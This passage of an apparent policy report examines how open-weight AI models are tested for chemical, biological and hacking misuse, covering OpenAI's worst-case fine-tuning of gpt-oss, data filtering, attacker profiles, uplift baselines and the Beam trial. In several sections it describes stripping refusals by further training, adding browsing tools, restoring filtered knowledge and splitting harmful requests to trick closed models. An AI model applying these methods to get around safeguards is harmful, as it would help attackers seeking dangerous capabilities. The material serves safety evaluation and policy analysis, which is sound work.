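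Grading should also penalise errors. SecureBio's World-Class Biology test does this for 96 open-ended questions, using expert-written rubrics that list the required content and the relevant scientific mistakes. Reflection reports that the best open-weight model got 48 percent of these answers right and Beam got 38 percent, while biologists with doctorates averaged less than 14 percent. One test is not enough to rank models by danger. Beam came eighth on this test and first on the pathogen test, although the top five there were within one percentage point of each other.

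A good rubric also reduces the expertise that the grader needs. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six configurations of inexpensive AI models answer 24 exam questions and then grade all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6 percent of the variation in the marks, and differences between the graders only 0.2 percent. Almost all the benefit of the rubric came from the official answer it contained, so the expertise went into writing the rubric.

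The study is small and concerns ordinary exam questions. It mainly shows that the graders agreed, but graders can agree on a wrong mark, particularly if the official answer is wrong or omits a valid alternative. Reflection's marking raises a related concern because the three AI models that voted on whether each World-Class Biology answer was correct were among the 13 models being compared. Lin found no sign that graders with a rubric favoured models from their own family, which is somewhat reassuring, but a sample marked by human experts would be stronger evidence.

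### Using experts as graders

When a tester calls a modified model dangerous, specialists should grade at least some of its answers without knowing which model wrote them. An expert who knows that a text came from an "uncensored" model may overestimate the threat or dismiss the text too quickly. Refusals would identify the original model, so a blind comparison works best when every text attempts an answer. A tester could mix answers from small and large modified models with answers written by people, and add a few texts with deliberate errors to see whether the graders catch them. Two experts should grade each answer independently.

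McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should publish about a chemical or biological test so that outsiders can judge it. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Under their standard, a report should describe who the graders were and how far they agreed, or, if a model did the grading, whether anyone compared its marks with those of people or other AI graders. It should explain how the marking criteria were written and checked for quality. It should also give the number of questions, the uncertainty in the scores, and a human result for comparison or a reason for not having one.

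The standard also requires testers to say what result would have shown that the model has the dangerous capability and what result would have ruled it out. This is hard to do for a demonstration like the one in May. If any reply to a weapons question counts as proof of danger, even a wrong one, the test had only one possible outcome. Testers can be proved wrong if they fix the criterion in advance, for example by requiring two toxicologists to independently judge the essential steps correct.

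Secrecy is an obstacle because a rubric for a dangerous task contains information that nobody should publish. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving the sensitive details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

### Safeguards that remove knowledge

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. A developer can instead remove certain documents from the training text to try to keep the model from acquiring dangerous knowledge. An attacker would gain little by altering such a model to comply, because it would have no good answers to give. It might comply with 95 percent of requests and still have a corrected score near zero.

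*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove biology documents that could serve both research and weapons. The strictest filter removed 8 to 10 percent of the documents, and the version that used an AI classifier to review flagged documents took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on WMDP biology questions that didn't list the options.

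The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens of this text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues say this still isn't a large amount in absolute terms, and anyone equipped to do further training could easily use more. The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material to train on, since WMDP and its associated data cost more than $200,000 to produce.

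Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of research papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, because they lacked particular facts but could still use a text that contained them. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's handling of the topic prevented this at first, but no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the text.

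How much this limit matters depends on how easy the information is to find. A modified model connected to a search engine can fetch a published paper, so filtering gives little protection for facts that a simple search turns up. It should help more with knowledge scattered over many specialist papers, or that a beginner wouldn't know to look for. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can do without knowing any particular fact.

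Their results come from small models not trained as chat assistants, and only from biology questions with fixed answers. Still, one of their experiments adds to the doubts about multiple choice. When they interfered with the filtered models' internal calculations, scores rose on questions that listed the options but not on questions that didn't. They suspect the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options. A tester using only ordinary multiple choice might have concluded that the dangerous knowledge was still there.

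A test of a filtered model should therefore include questions without answer choices, and the model should answer each one twice, once unaided and once with the documents a determined user could find.

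## Testing the most capable version an attacker could make

An attacker who has a model's weights can remove its refusals, train it further on a chosen subject, let it search documents for what it doesn't know, connect it to other software or let it attempt a task many times. A test of the released model covers none of this, so a low score doesn't show that an altered version would also score low.

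Testing a model with its refusals removed shows what it can already do, but not what it could learn to do with further training. In worst-case fine-tuning, which OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning, the evaluator trains the model to be as capable as possible at a dangerous kind of task and then tests it. The trained model may have abilities that the original lacks, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to know what other people could build from them.

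### Choosing the attacker

How far to train the model, and with what data and tools, depends on which attackers the evaluator is worried about. Tse, Galeev and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes four kinds of attacker. Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can alter a model with public software and a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out tasks. Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data and computing power comparable to a model developer's.

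A professional team can share its altered model for anyone to download, so the skill needed to make a dangerous version is a poor guide to who could use it. The hardware needed to run it is a better guide, since the largest models need far more computing power than most people have.

The cost of an attack also varies widely. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even if a safeguard withstands thousands of steps of further training, an attacker might complete those steps in minutes for tens of dollars. When OpenAI tested its own open-weight model in 2025, it assumed an attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing. "Fine-tuned" could describe either case, so readers also need to know how much the testers spent and what data they used.

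Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers profile the attacker they have in mind before they test, much as medical researchers write down their analysis plan before a trial. The profile covers six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

Zhang compared the safety policies that twelve AI companies had published by April 2026 and found little consistency in how they described attackers. For hacking, the company Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and NVIDIA described no attacker for either weapons or hacking.

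For example, the number of attempts allowed can greatly change the result. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. An attacker has about a 10 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts (1 − 0.98⁵) and about an 87 percent chance in a hundred (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A tester could honestly report either number. The higher one is realistic for someone who searches public code for flaws on a private machine, where failures have few consequences. It would be misleading for someone who has to buy materials for each attempt or who can't tell a successful answer from a failed one.

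### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model in two sizes, in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger version as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the means to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but not the resources to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own best training methods, which few outsiders could match.

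The researchers tested the original model, a version trained only to stop refusing, and versions trained further for biology or cybersecurity. The training to stop refusing brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left general ability intact. They then added specialist material and web browsing practice for biology, and practice on hacking puzzles for cybersecurity.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of what it calls "High" capability, which in biology means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should fall short too. This reasoning depends on OpenAI's earlier judgement of o3 being right. The comparison also included three open-weight models that people could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528,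 Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology results

The largest visible change was on Gryphon Free Response, a set of questions requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The original gpt-oss scored about zero because it refused every question. After the further training, it scored above the roughly 20 percent that OpenAI gives for human experts. The first score therefore showed that the refusals worked but did not measure the model's underlying knowledge.

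Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The specialist training seems to have added less. The researchers put extra effort into teaching the model to find errors in protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions), because early experiments had shown that it trailed experts most at this task. It remained below the expert level after this training. On one of these tests, the expert level was 54 percent, the score of a specialist who does better than 80 percent of the others.

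| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference |
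| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |

The last test is the hardest to pass by recall. Biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had used themselves that nobody could find online, then described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly. Both before and after fine-tuning, gpt-oss did significantly better on these practical problems than the other open-weight models, which people could already download.

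SecureBio also ran four of its own tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after it had finished its analysis.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but wouldn't advance the frontier, and these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The tests support the claim that the increase was small, but they can't show that it was harmless, because a small increase in a test score may or may not help a person attempting the task.

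### The effect of filtering biology data

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the text it used to train gpt-oss and had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability that was trained without that reduction. They removed o4-mini's refusals as well. The two models did about equally well on biology, so halving the data seems to have had little effect.

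This seems to conflict with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models did no better than chance on biology questions without answer options. But O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, whereas a model trained on half of a large biology collection still has many chances to learn the same facts. The OpenAI comparison is also loose, because o4-mini and gpt-oss are different models and something besides the missing data may have affected their scores.

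Wallace and colleagues also suggested, more tentatively, that an attacker might not gain much by putting back the missing half of the biology data, since leaving it out had lowered the model's performance so little. But they did not try this, and they list it among the ways their test may have fallen short of the worst case.

### Why hacking ability barely rose

The cybersecurity training used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a message to find hidden text. The researchers kept a separate set of professional-level puzzles for the final test. The trained model scored slightly higher on these than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both models scored below o3. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks that a model had to break into through a series of steps. Without hints, every model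 failed on all five.

Removing refusals made no difference because the original gpt-oss had never refused any of these tasks, possibly because they were exercises that declared no criminal purpose. The browser didn't help much either. The model didn't use it in 74 percent of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4 percent. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those general skills, so a few hundred more puzzles could add little.

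More attempts would have raised the model's success rate, but slowly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach a 75 percent success rate on the professional set. They thought a well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when working privately, for example to find flaws in public code, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

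The assumptions about the attacker therefore mattered more in biology than in hacking. In biology, the downloaded model refused to answer until the attacker altered it. In hacking, spending a million dollars gave the attacker almost no advantage.

### Limits of the study

The OpenAI study aimed to test the worst case, but it did not establish a true upper limit. The training data were fairly small and had gaps. For instance, the hacking puzzles included plenty of cryptography but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The researchers gave the model only basic tools, although others had found that more elaborate software that splits a job among several copies of a model can improve results. They also used a near-final version of gpt-oss rather than the one OpenAI released.

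Tse and colleagues write that tests of altered models provide tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour than ordinary tests do. It would be safer to call the result a better lower bound. An evaluator who gets a dangerous ability out of a model has shown that it can be done, but a more inventive attacker might still succeed where an evaluator fails. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

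The comparison with other open-weight models was uneven. The researchers used various tricks to get past those models' refusals, but did not train them further or give them the same tools. With equal treatment, the other models would probably have scored higher, shrinking gpt-oss's lead. OpenAI's estimate of the added risk is therefore, if anything, too high. The study also doesn't show how dangerous DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could become in the hands of the same attacker.

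In a fairer comparison, which used the released gpt-oss without a browser, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, each can look acceptable while the total risk rises to a level nobody would have accepted in one step.

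OpenAI also ran the study on its own product before a release it wanted to make. It published awkward results, including the score on TroubleshootingBench and the apparent failure of its data reduction. SecureBio's involvement also provided some outside evidence. Still, OpenAI chose the training, most of the tests and the threshold, and outsiders can't repeat the work exactly because it kept the details and the altered models private.

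### Open-weight models since gpt-oss

The gpt-oss results describe the models of mid-2025, and stronger open-weight models have come out since. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) dates Kimi K3 to July 2026, GLM-5.3 to August and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to September. Their developers claim scores between 88 and 91 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical computing tasks, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). OpenAI claims 88.8 percent for its closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

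Those comparisons don't include gpt-oss, but the newer models have almost certainly overtaken it. Even after worst-case training, gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones in general capability. The leading open-weight models should therefore be comparable to closed models about a year newer than o3.

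The lag is similar in hacking, where the British government's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). OpenAI's finding that no model could break into its simulated networks without hints therefore doesn't show what a modified model could do now. Its finding that domain training added little may not hold for newer models either, since a model with better general skills might learn more from the same puzzles.

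### What developers publish

Few developers report tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems* reviewed the technical reports of ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only OpenAI reported testing altered versions of its model. The reports on Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 did not mention any such test. The paper stresses that companies may have run tests they did not describe. Google mentioned internal evaluations to the Financial Times, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether those included altered versions.

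Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reached much the same conclusion in a larger review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. They argue that developers mostly use tests designed for closed models, which don't account for the particular risks of publishing weights. They proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

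Meta has at least described what it intends to test. According to Zhang, the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to modelling "competent, incentivized adversaries" and to considering their money, computing power and access to laboratories and restricted materials. For chemical and biological weapons, it distinguishes small groups with low or moderate skill from well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. This is a sensible basis for a worst-case test, but a policy doesn't show what such a test would find. This version also appeared more than a year after Llama 3.3, so it is not evidence of how Meta tested the model that the Financial Times altered.

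Zhang notes that most of the companies that have published detailed descriptions of attackers sell closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax largely haven't published any. Open-weight developers need these descriptions more, because they can't respond to an attacker they failed to anticipate the way a company that runs its own model can.

Z.AI took a more cautious approach to GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at the company, report that it first gave the model to vetted security partners, then offered broader access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives testers time to find problems while the developer can still act on them. But their account of the release includes no scores, with or without safeguards, so readers have to trust the company's judgement.

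FAR.AI's results for Llama 3 are the best argument for publishing scores both with and without safeguards, since the larger models' greater danger became visible only after their safeguards were removed. The score with safeguards is still useful because it shows what a casual user would get, but for an open-weight model it covers only users who don't modify the model.

A third score, for a model also given further training and tools, would show how much an attacker gains from each step. With gpt-oss, the steps that mattered most in biology were among the cheaper ones. If other models behave the same way, a tester with a modest budget could learn a lot by removing the refusals and adding a browser. But they may not, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss intensively, and a less polished model might gain more from specialist training.

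### Official rules and proposed standards

Governments have mostly required developers to explain their safety practices rather than run a particular test. Zhang's examples are California's SB 53, which makes developers of the most advanced models disclose how they manage risk, and the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies can comply with the AI Act, goes further for the most capable models. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, providers of openly licensed models that pose a systemic risk still have to evaluate them, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections.

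The code also treats anyone who changes a model after its release as its provider, with a provider's duties, if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This could cover a business that trains an open-weight model further for its own product. It will do little about somebody who removes the refusals and uploads the result anonymously, so usually no one after the original developer can be expected to test for that outcome.

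In China, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, has asked developers and open-source communities to take on duties that are mainly about disclosure: drawing up shared rules, specifying prohibited uses and telling users about the risks of a downloaded model.

The framework by Tse and colleagues is voluntary but more specific. It treats worst-case tests, in which the model is trained further, as a necessary step before the release of an advanced open-weight model. Under its rules, a developer should publish the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and the altered versions that others might make. It also recommends a lower danger threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer can't monitor use or correct a mistake later. Z.AI's part in writing the framework is encouraging, because the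 company would bear the burden of these rules itself.

### Cost and secrecy

The obvious objection to worst-case testing is that it is expensive. An evaluator who wants to imitate an attacker with a million dollars may have to spend a comparable amount, then repeat the work for each field and each major new model. There are also many possible ways to alter a model, and nobody yet knows which attacks a tester can safely leave out. *Open Technical Problems* describes exhaustive testing as computationally prohibitive, because even one method has many settings, and a safeguard that resists one attack may fail against another.

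A university group or small company could not afford this testing for every model, and for most models it would be a waste of money. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step test for deciding whether a required evaluation is worth the burden. The burden includes computing, development effort and disruption to a model's deployment, according to *Science Policy Forum Paper*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive is a co-author. The evaluation must also provide meaningful information about the risk.

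Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified checks. Developers would test again after any major change to the training, the tools or the form of release. This is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but as closed models improve, an open-weight model of a given ability falls further behind them and qualifies for lighter checks, even though it is no less dangerous. A fixed threshold for dangerous ability would prevent this.

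Secrecy is a harder problem, because a full description of how the evaluators made a model more dangerous would help others do the same, and the altered model would be a hazard if it leaked. OpenAI withheld the altered weights and published only a general account of its training, arguing that the benefits of this much openness outweighed the risk. That seems right, since a team capable of using the account would already know nearly all of it.

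If a company keeps its method secret, nobody outside can check whether the evaluators tried hard enough. A half-hearted attempt to make a model dangerous produces a reassuring score, and a developer eager to release has a motive not to test thoroughly. Zhang's attacker profile would help, because a company can publish the assumed budget, time, skills and number of attempts without explaining the method. The best check on the method itself would be for an independent laboratory with access to the weights to make its own attempt before release and publish the scores.

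## Choosing what to compare a modified model with

Any estimate of uplift needs a baseline, which is the alternative people would otherwise use. The May report compared each modified model only with its original version. But if the original Llama 3.3 refuses a request, the person can turn to a search engine, a textbook or another model, so how much the modified version adds depends on how good those alternatives are.

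### Five possible baselines

Suppose beginners write a plan for a difficult technical task and experts mark each plan out of 100. Beginners who use a new modified model average 50. The table compares that score with those for five alternatives, using invented numbers.

| Baseline | Beginners' average score | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 5 | 45 |
| The internet | 30 | 20 |
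| A closed model with its safeguards | 35 | 15 |
| The best existing open-weight model, also modified | 50 | 0 |
| Guidance from a human expert | 80 | −30 |

The new model makes the same contribution to the plans in every row, but a tester could honestly report an uplift of either 45 points or zero.

Comparing a modified model with having no help at all is a poor guide to misuse, because almost everyone can use the internet. Readers tend to make this comparison when a demonstration doesn't specify what to compare the model with.

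The internet is a more realistic baseline, but its strength depends on how much time people have and which tools they can use. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving the comparison group search engines, documentation and other ordinary resources, so that people without the model don't look artificially weak. Testers should also report which search engine people used, because many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the links, and a group that reads those answers is getting some help from a model.

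A closed model is a difficult baseline because some people get past its safeguards. For its biology comparison with gpt-oss, OpenAI used a version of o3 that didn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues treated its results as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. The public couldn't use that version, so a real attacker would probably have got less from o3, and gpt-oss would have added more than the comparison suggests. Test scores also don't measure the risk of getting caught, which is higher on a service the company can monitor.

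An existing open-weight model is the natural baseline for a developer deciding whether to publish another one. The comparison is fair only if the tester also removes the existing model's refusals and gives it the same tools.

Comparing a model with human experts helps show how good its answers are, but it can make the model look much more important than it is. On SecureBio's pathogen test, for example, Beam scored about 30 points above the median expert but only 0.3 points above GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that people could already download.

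### Information that is already public

People who defend open models often argue that a model only repeats what anyone can find. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that both open models and the internet can provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. They add that a lack of information may not be the main barrier to carrying out a biological attack.

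This objection works well against the newspaper's toxin question, where the modified Llama saved its user at most a few minutes with a reference book. A careful user would still have to look up the number to check it, and the number alone doesn't help anyone obtain or make the toxin.

The objection is weaker when the task needs many facts from different places. A person has to find the relevant sources, choose between those that disagree, notice mistakes and adapt the instructions to the equipment at hand. An expert can do this from experience, but a beginner who finds two conflicting public procedures may not know which is right.

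In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. This can happen even if every fact in the plan is already on the internet.

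A beginner can't reliably spot a modified model's errors, so testers need to measure whether its help outweighs them. Harmless tasks are enough for a first test. Testers could ask beginners to look up a value, choose between two conflicting references, find the error in a procedure and adapt the procedure to different equipment. One group would use the modified model and the other only the internet, with the same time limit.

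The public-information objection would be largely right if the model helped only with looking up the value. If it also helped people choose, correct and adapt, it would add judgement that the public sources don't provide by themselves. The newspaper's toxin question covered only the lookup, which is the easiest of these tasks.

### The argument for marginal risk

Marginal risk extends the same comparison from one person's task to society as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues include both closed models and existing technology, such as web search, among the alternatives. They argue that without such a comparison, researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. One may point out that a model gives accurate information about a pathogen, and another that the information was never secret.

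Kapoor and colleagues propose that a study of misuse should describe the threat and the likely attackers, then state the level of risk and the defences that exist without open models. It should give evidence of the added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. When they assessed seven earlier studies this way, they found six incomplete. They judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong.

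The method can also count against open models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake intimate images of real people, because users with little skill can tailor open image models to a particular person. They judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. That judgement dates from February 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since.

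In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, or NTIA, applied the same idea in a government report on models with widely available weights. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- The risk is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from less powerful AI models.
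- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

The purpose was to avoid stricter rules for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA (2024) called for the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them.

The argument is strongest when criminals can already download an equally capable model. Withholding the new one then doesn't reduce their options, and researchers and businesses lose any benefits it would have brought.

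NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute one more. It added that researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release, when nobody can recall it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for dangers nobody has thought of and doesn't weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

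### How small steps add up

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 30 points below the level at which a model would be unacceptably dangerous, and each new release scores 3 points higher than the best one before it. The tenth release reaches that level, although every developer could truthfully describe its own contribution as small.

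Ten companies might make the ten releases, each adding no more than 3 points. A rule that called for closer scrutiny only when a model was at least 5 points ahead would never apply. If the test had a margin of error of 4 points, each developer could even report no clear difference from the existing models.

Measuring from a fixed starting point would make the trend obvious, because the total would be 15 points after five releases and 27 after nine. A limit of 20 points, set in advance to leave some margin, would stop the seventh release.

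The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It supports using marginal risk but says that companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk. For the same reason, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI accepted in their gpt-oss study that developers should consider absolute (total) risk as well as marginal risk. They also think that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models might eventually reach the "High" capability level that gpt-oss fell short of.

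A defender of marginal risk could answer that blocking the tenth release would achieve little, because the ninth is already only 3 points below the danger level. That fairly describes one developer's choice, but a government or an industry agreement can apply a limit to every developer and so stop the sequence earlier. The last 3 points may also matter more than the first 3 if they are what allows a beginner to complete the task.

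Better defences, such as faster detection of an outbreak, might make a given capability less dangerous. That would be a good reason to raise the limit for what counts as dangerous, but the arrival of other dangerous models would not. Tse and colleagues use fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings, and they include society's ability to withstand harm in their assessment. They note that nobody has yet worked out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

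The baseline has already changed. OpenAI's gpt-oss study used Kimi K2 as its baseline, and about a year later Reflection used the newer Kimi K3 for Beam.

### The Beam trial

Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, Reflection ran a small trial to see whether Beam gave beginners more help with a biological weapon than Kimi K3 did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the trial and uses it as one piece of evidence about marginal risk.

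An outside firm recruited people with no scientific or technical education and no schooling beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and none knew which model they had. Reflection excluded one more person who did not finish. Each participant had five hours to write a laboratory plan for reconstructing the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which scientists have already reconstructed. They could use only their assigned model, and nobody did any laboratory work.

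Nemesys Insights, a company that also took part in the study by Gupta and colleagues, developed the marking scheme with two outside experts. The scheme listed 14 things a workable plan should contain, weighted by importance. These made up 80 percent of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan progressed through the stages in order. The scheme left out several key elements so that the document itself would not be dangerous.

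| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person who used Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total. If this person would have done equally well with either model, swapping them with someone from the Beam group who scored zero would make Beam's mean about 6 and Kimi K3's about 1, reversing the result.

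Reflection says that the difference is not statistically significant and that a few participants can strongly affect the averages. It also says that the trial did not test laboratory skill, access to materials or whether the plans would work, and that the results may not apply to other pathogens. The company nonetheless concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

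That conclusion is too strong. The trial had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure uplift over the internet for either model. This hardly matters for the 17 people who scored zero, because they gained nothing that the marking scheme could detect. It matters a great deal for the person who scored 56, who might have done just as well with a search engine or might have depended entirely on Kimi K3. One high scorer in a group of ten is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

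The trial is even weaker evidence about a modified Beam, because Reflection does not describe removing either model's refusals. In a separate test in the same report, Beam refused about 65 percent of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 percent. Beam's users may therefore have scored lower partly because Beam refused to help them. A fair comparison of misuse capability would use modified versions of both models.

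Reflection rated Beam's biological, chemical, hacking and loss-of-control risks "Limited". Under its definition, a Limited model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". A model could meet the second part while being quite dangerous if comparable models were equally dangerous, and the rating does not show how dangerous those models are.

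### Reporting relative and absolute results

Vaccaro and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a simple measure of uplift:

*U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it*

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. In the invented example above, the new model's ratio is 10 against no help, about 1.7 against the internet and 1 against the existing open model. The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare studies that score people differently, but it still depends on the task. In Anthropic's trials of its closed model Claude Opus 4, the ratio was 2.5 for plans to acquire biological weapons and 1.82 for reconstructing a virus.

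A ratio also doesn't show how large the scores are. An improvement from 1 to 5 points gives the same ratio as one from 15 to 75, though the second is far more likely to matter. If people without the model score zero, any success with it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may have enabled something previously impossible, which deserves the closest scrutiny. But a rise from 0 to 1 point triggers the same warning as a rise from 0 to 80, so readers also need the scores.

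The Beam trial shows how a ratio can exaggerate a difference in danger. Kimi K3's mean was more than 16 times Beam's, but the difference was only 6.2 points and came mostly from one person.

Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the scores along with the ratios and their uncertainty. They also recommend testing the model alone on the same task. If a modified model writes a good plan by itself but beginners who use it write poor ones, the problem is probably how they use it, and practice or better software might fix that. If the model alone does badly, a more skilled user will get less help from it.

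Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that a model is safe, particularly in a small trial. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that anyone claiming a model provides no meaningful uplift should set a limit in advance and show that any effect is smaller than that limit. They also advise recruiting enough participants to give the study at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect.

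Gupta and colleagues, most of whom work or worked at Amazon, ran a study large enough to show how relative and absolute results can differ. In a controlled exercise, 527 people with little training in the relevant field planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group had only the internet, another used an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised their plans with it. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model.

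The researchers called uplift material only if, for both new and revised plans, a score rose by at least 10 percent of its scale and the rise was statistically significant. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Yet the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69 percent of chemical cases and 68 percent of radiological ones. Since these ratings were nearly equal, the difference in uplift must come from what people could do without the model or how well they used its advice. Judging only the model's answers would have missed this difference.

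The chemical plans that people wrote with the model exceeded a fixed threshold for the likelihood of mass casualties, which the researchers had based on historical attempts. Measuring only uplift would have missed this. The internet-only plans might have exceeded the threshold too, in which case the model was not the cause, but a government preparing for such attacks would still need to know.

Amazon then trained the model further to address the weaknesses the study found and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in follow-up tests. Users of an open-weight model can undo such fixes, so for that kind of model the results from before the fixes would remain the better guide to misuse.

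## Biological and chemical weapons: what trials with people have found

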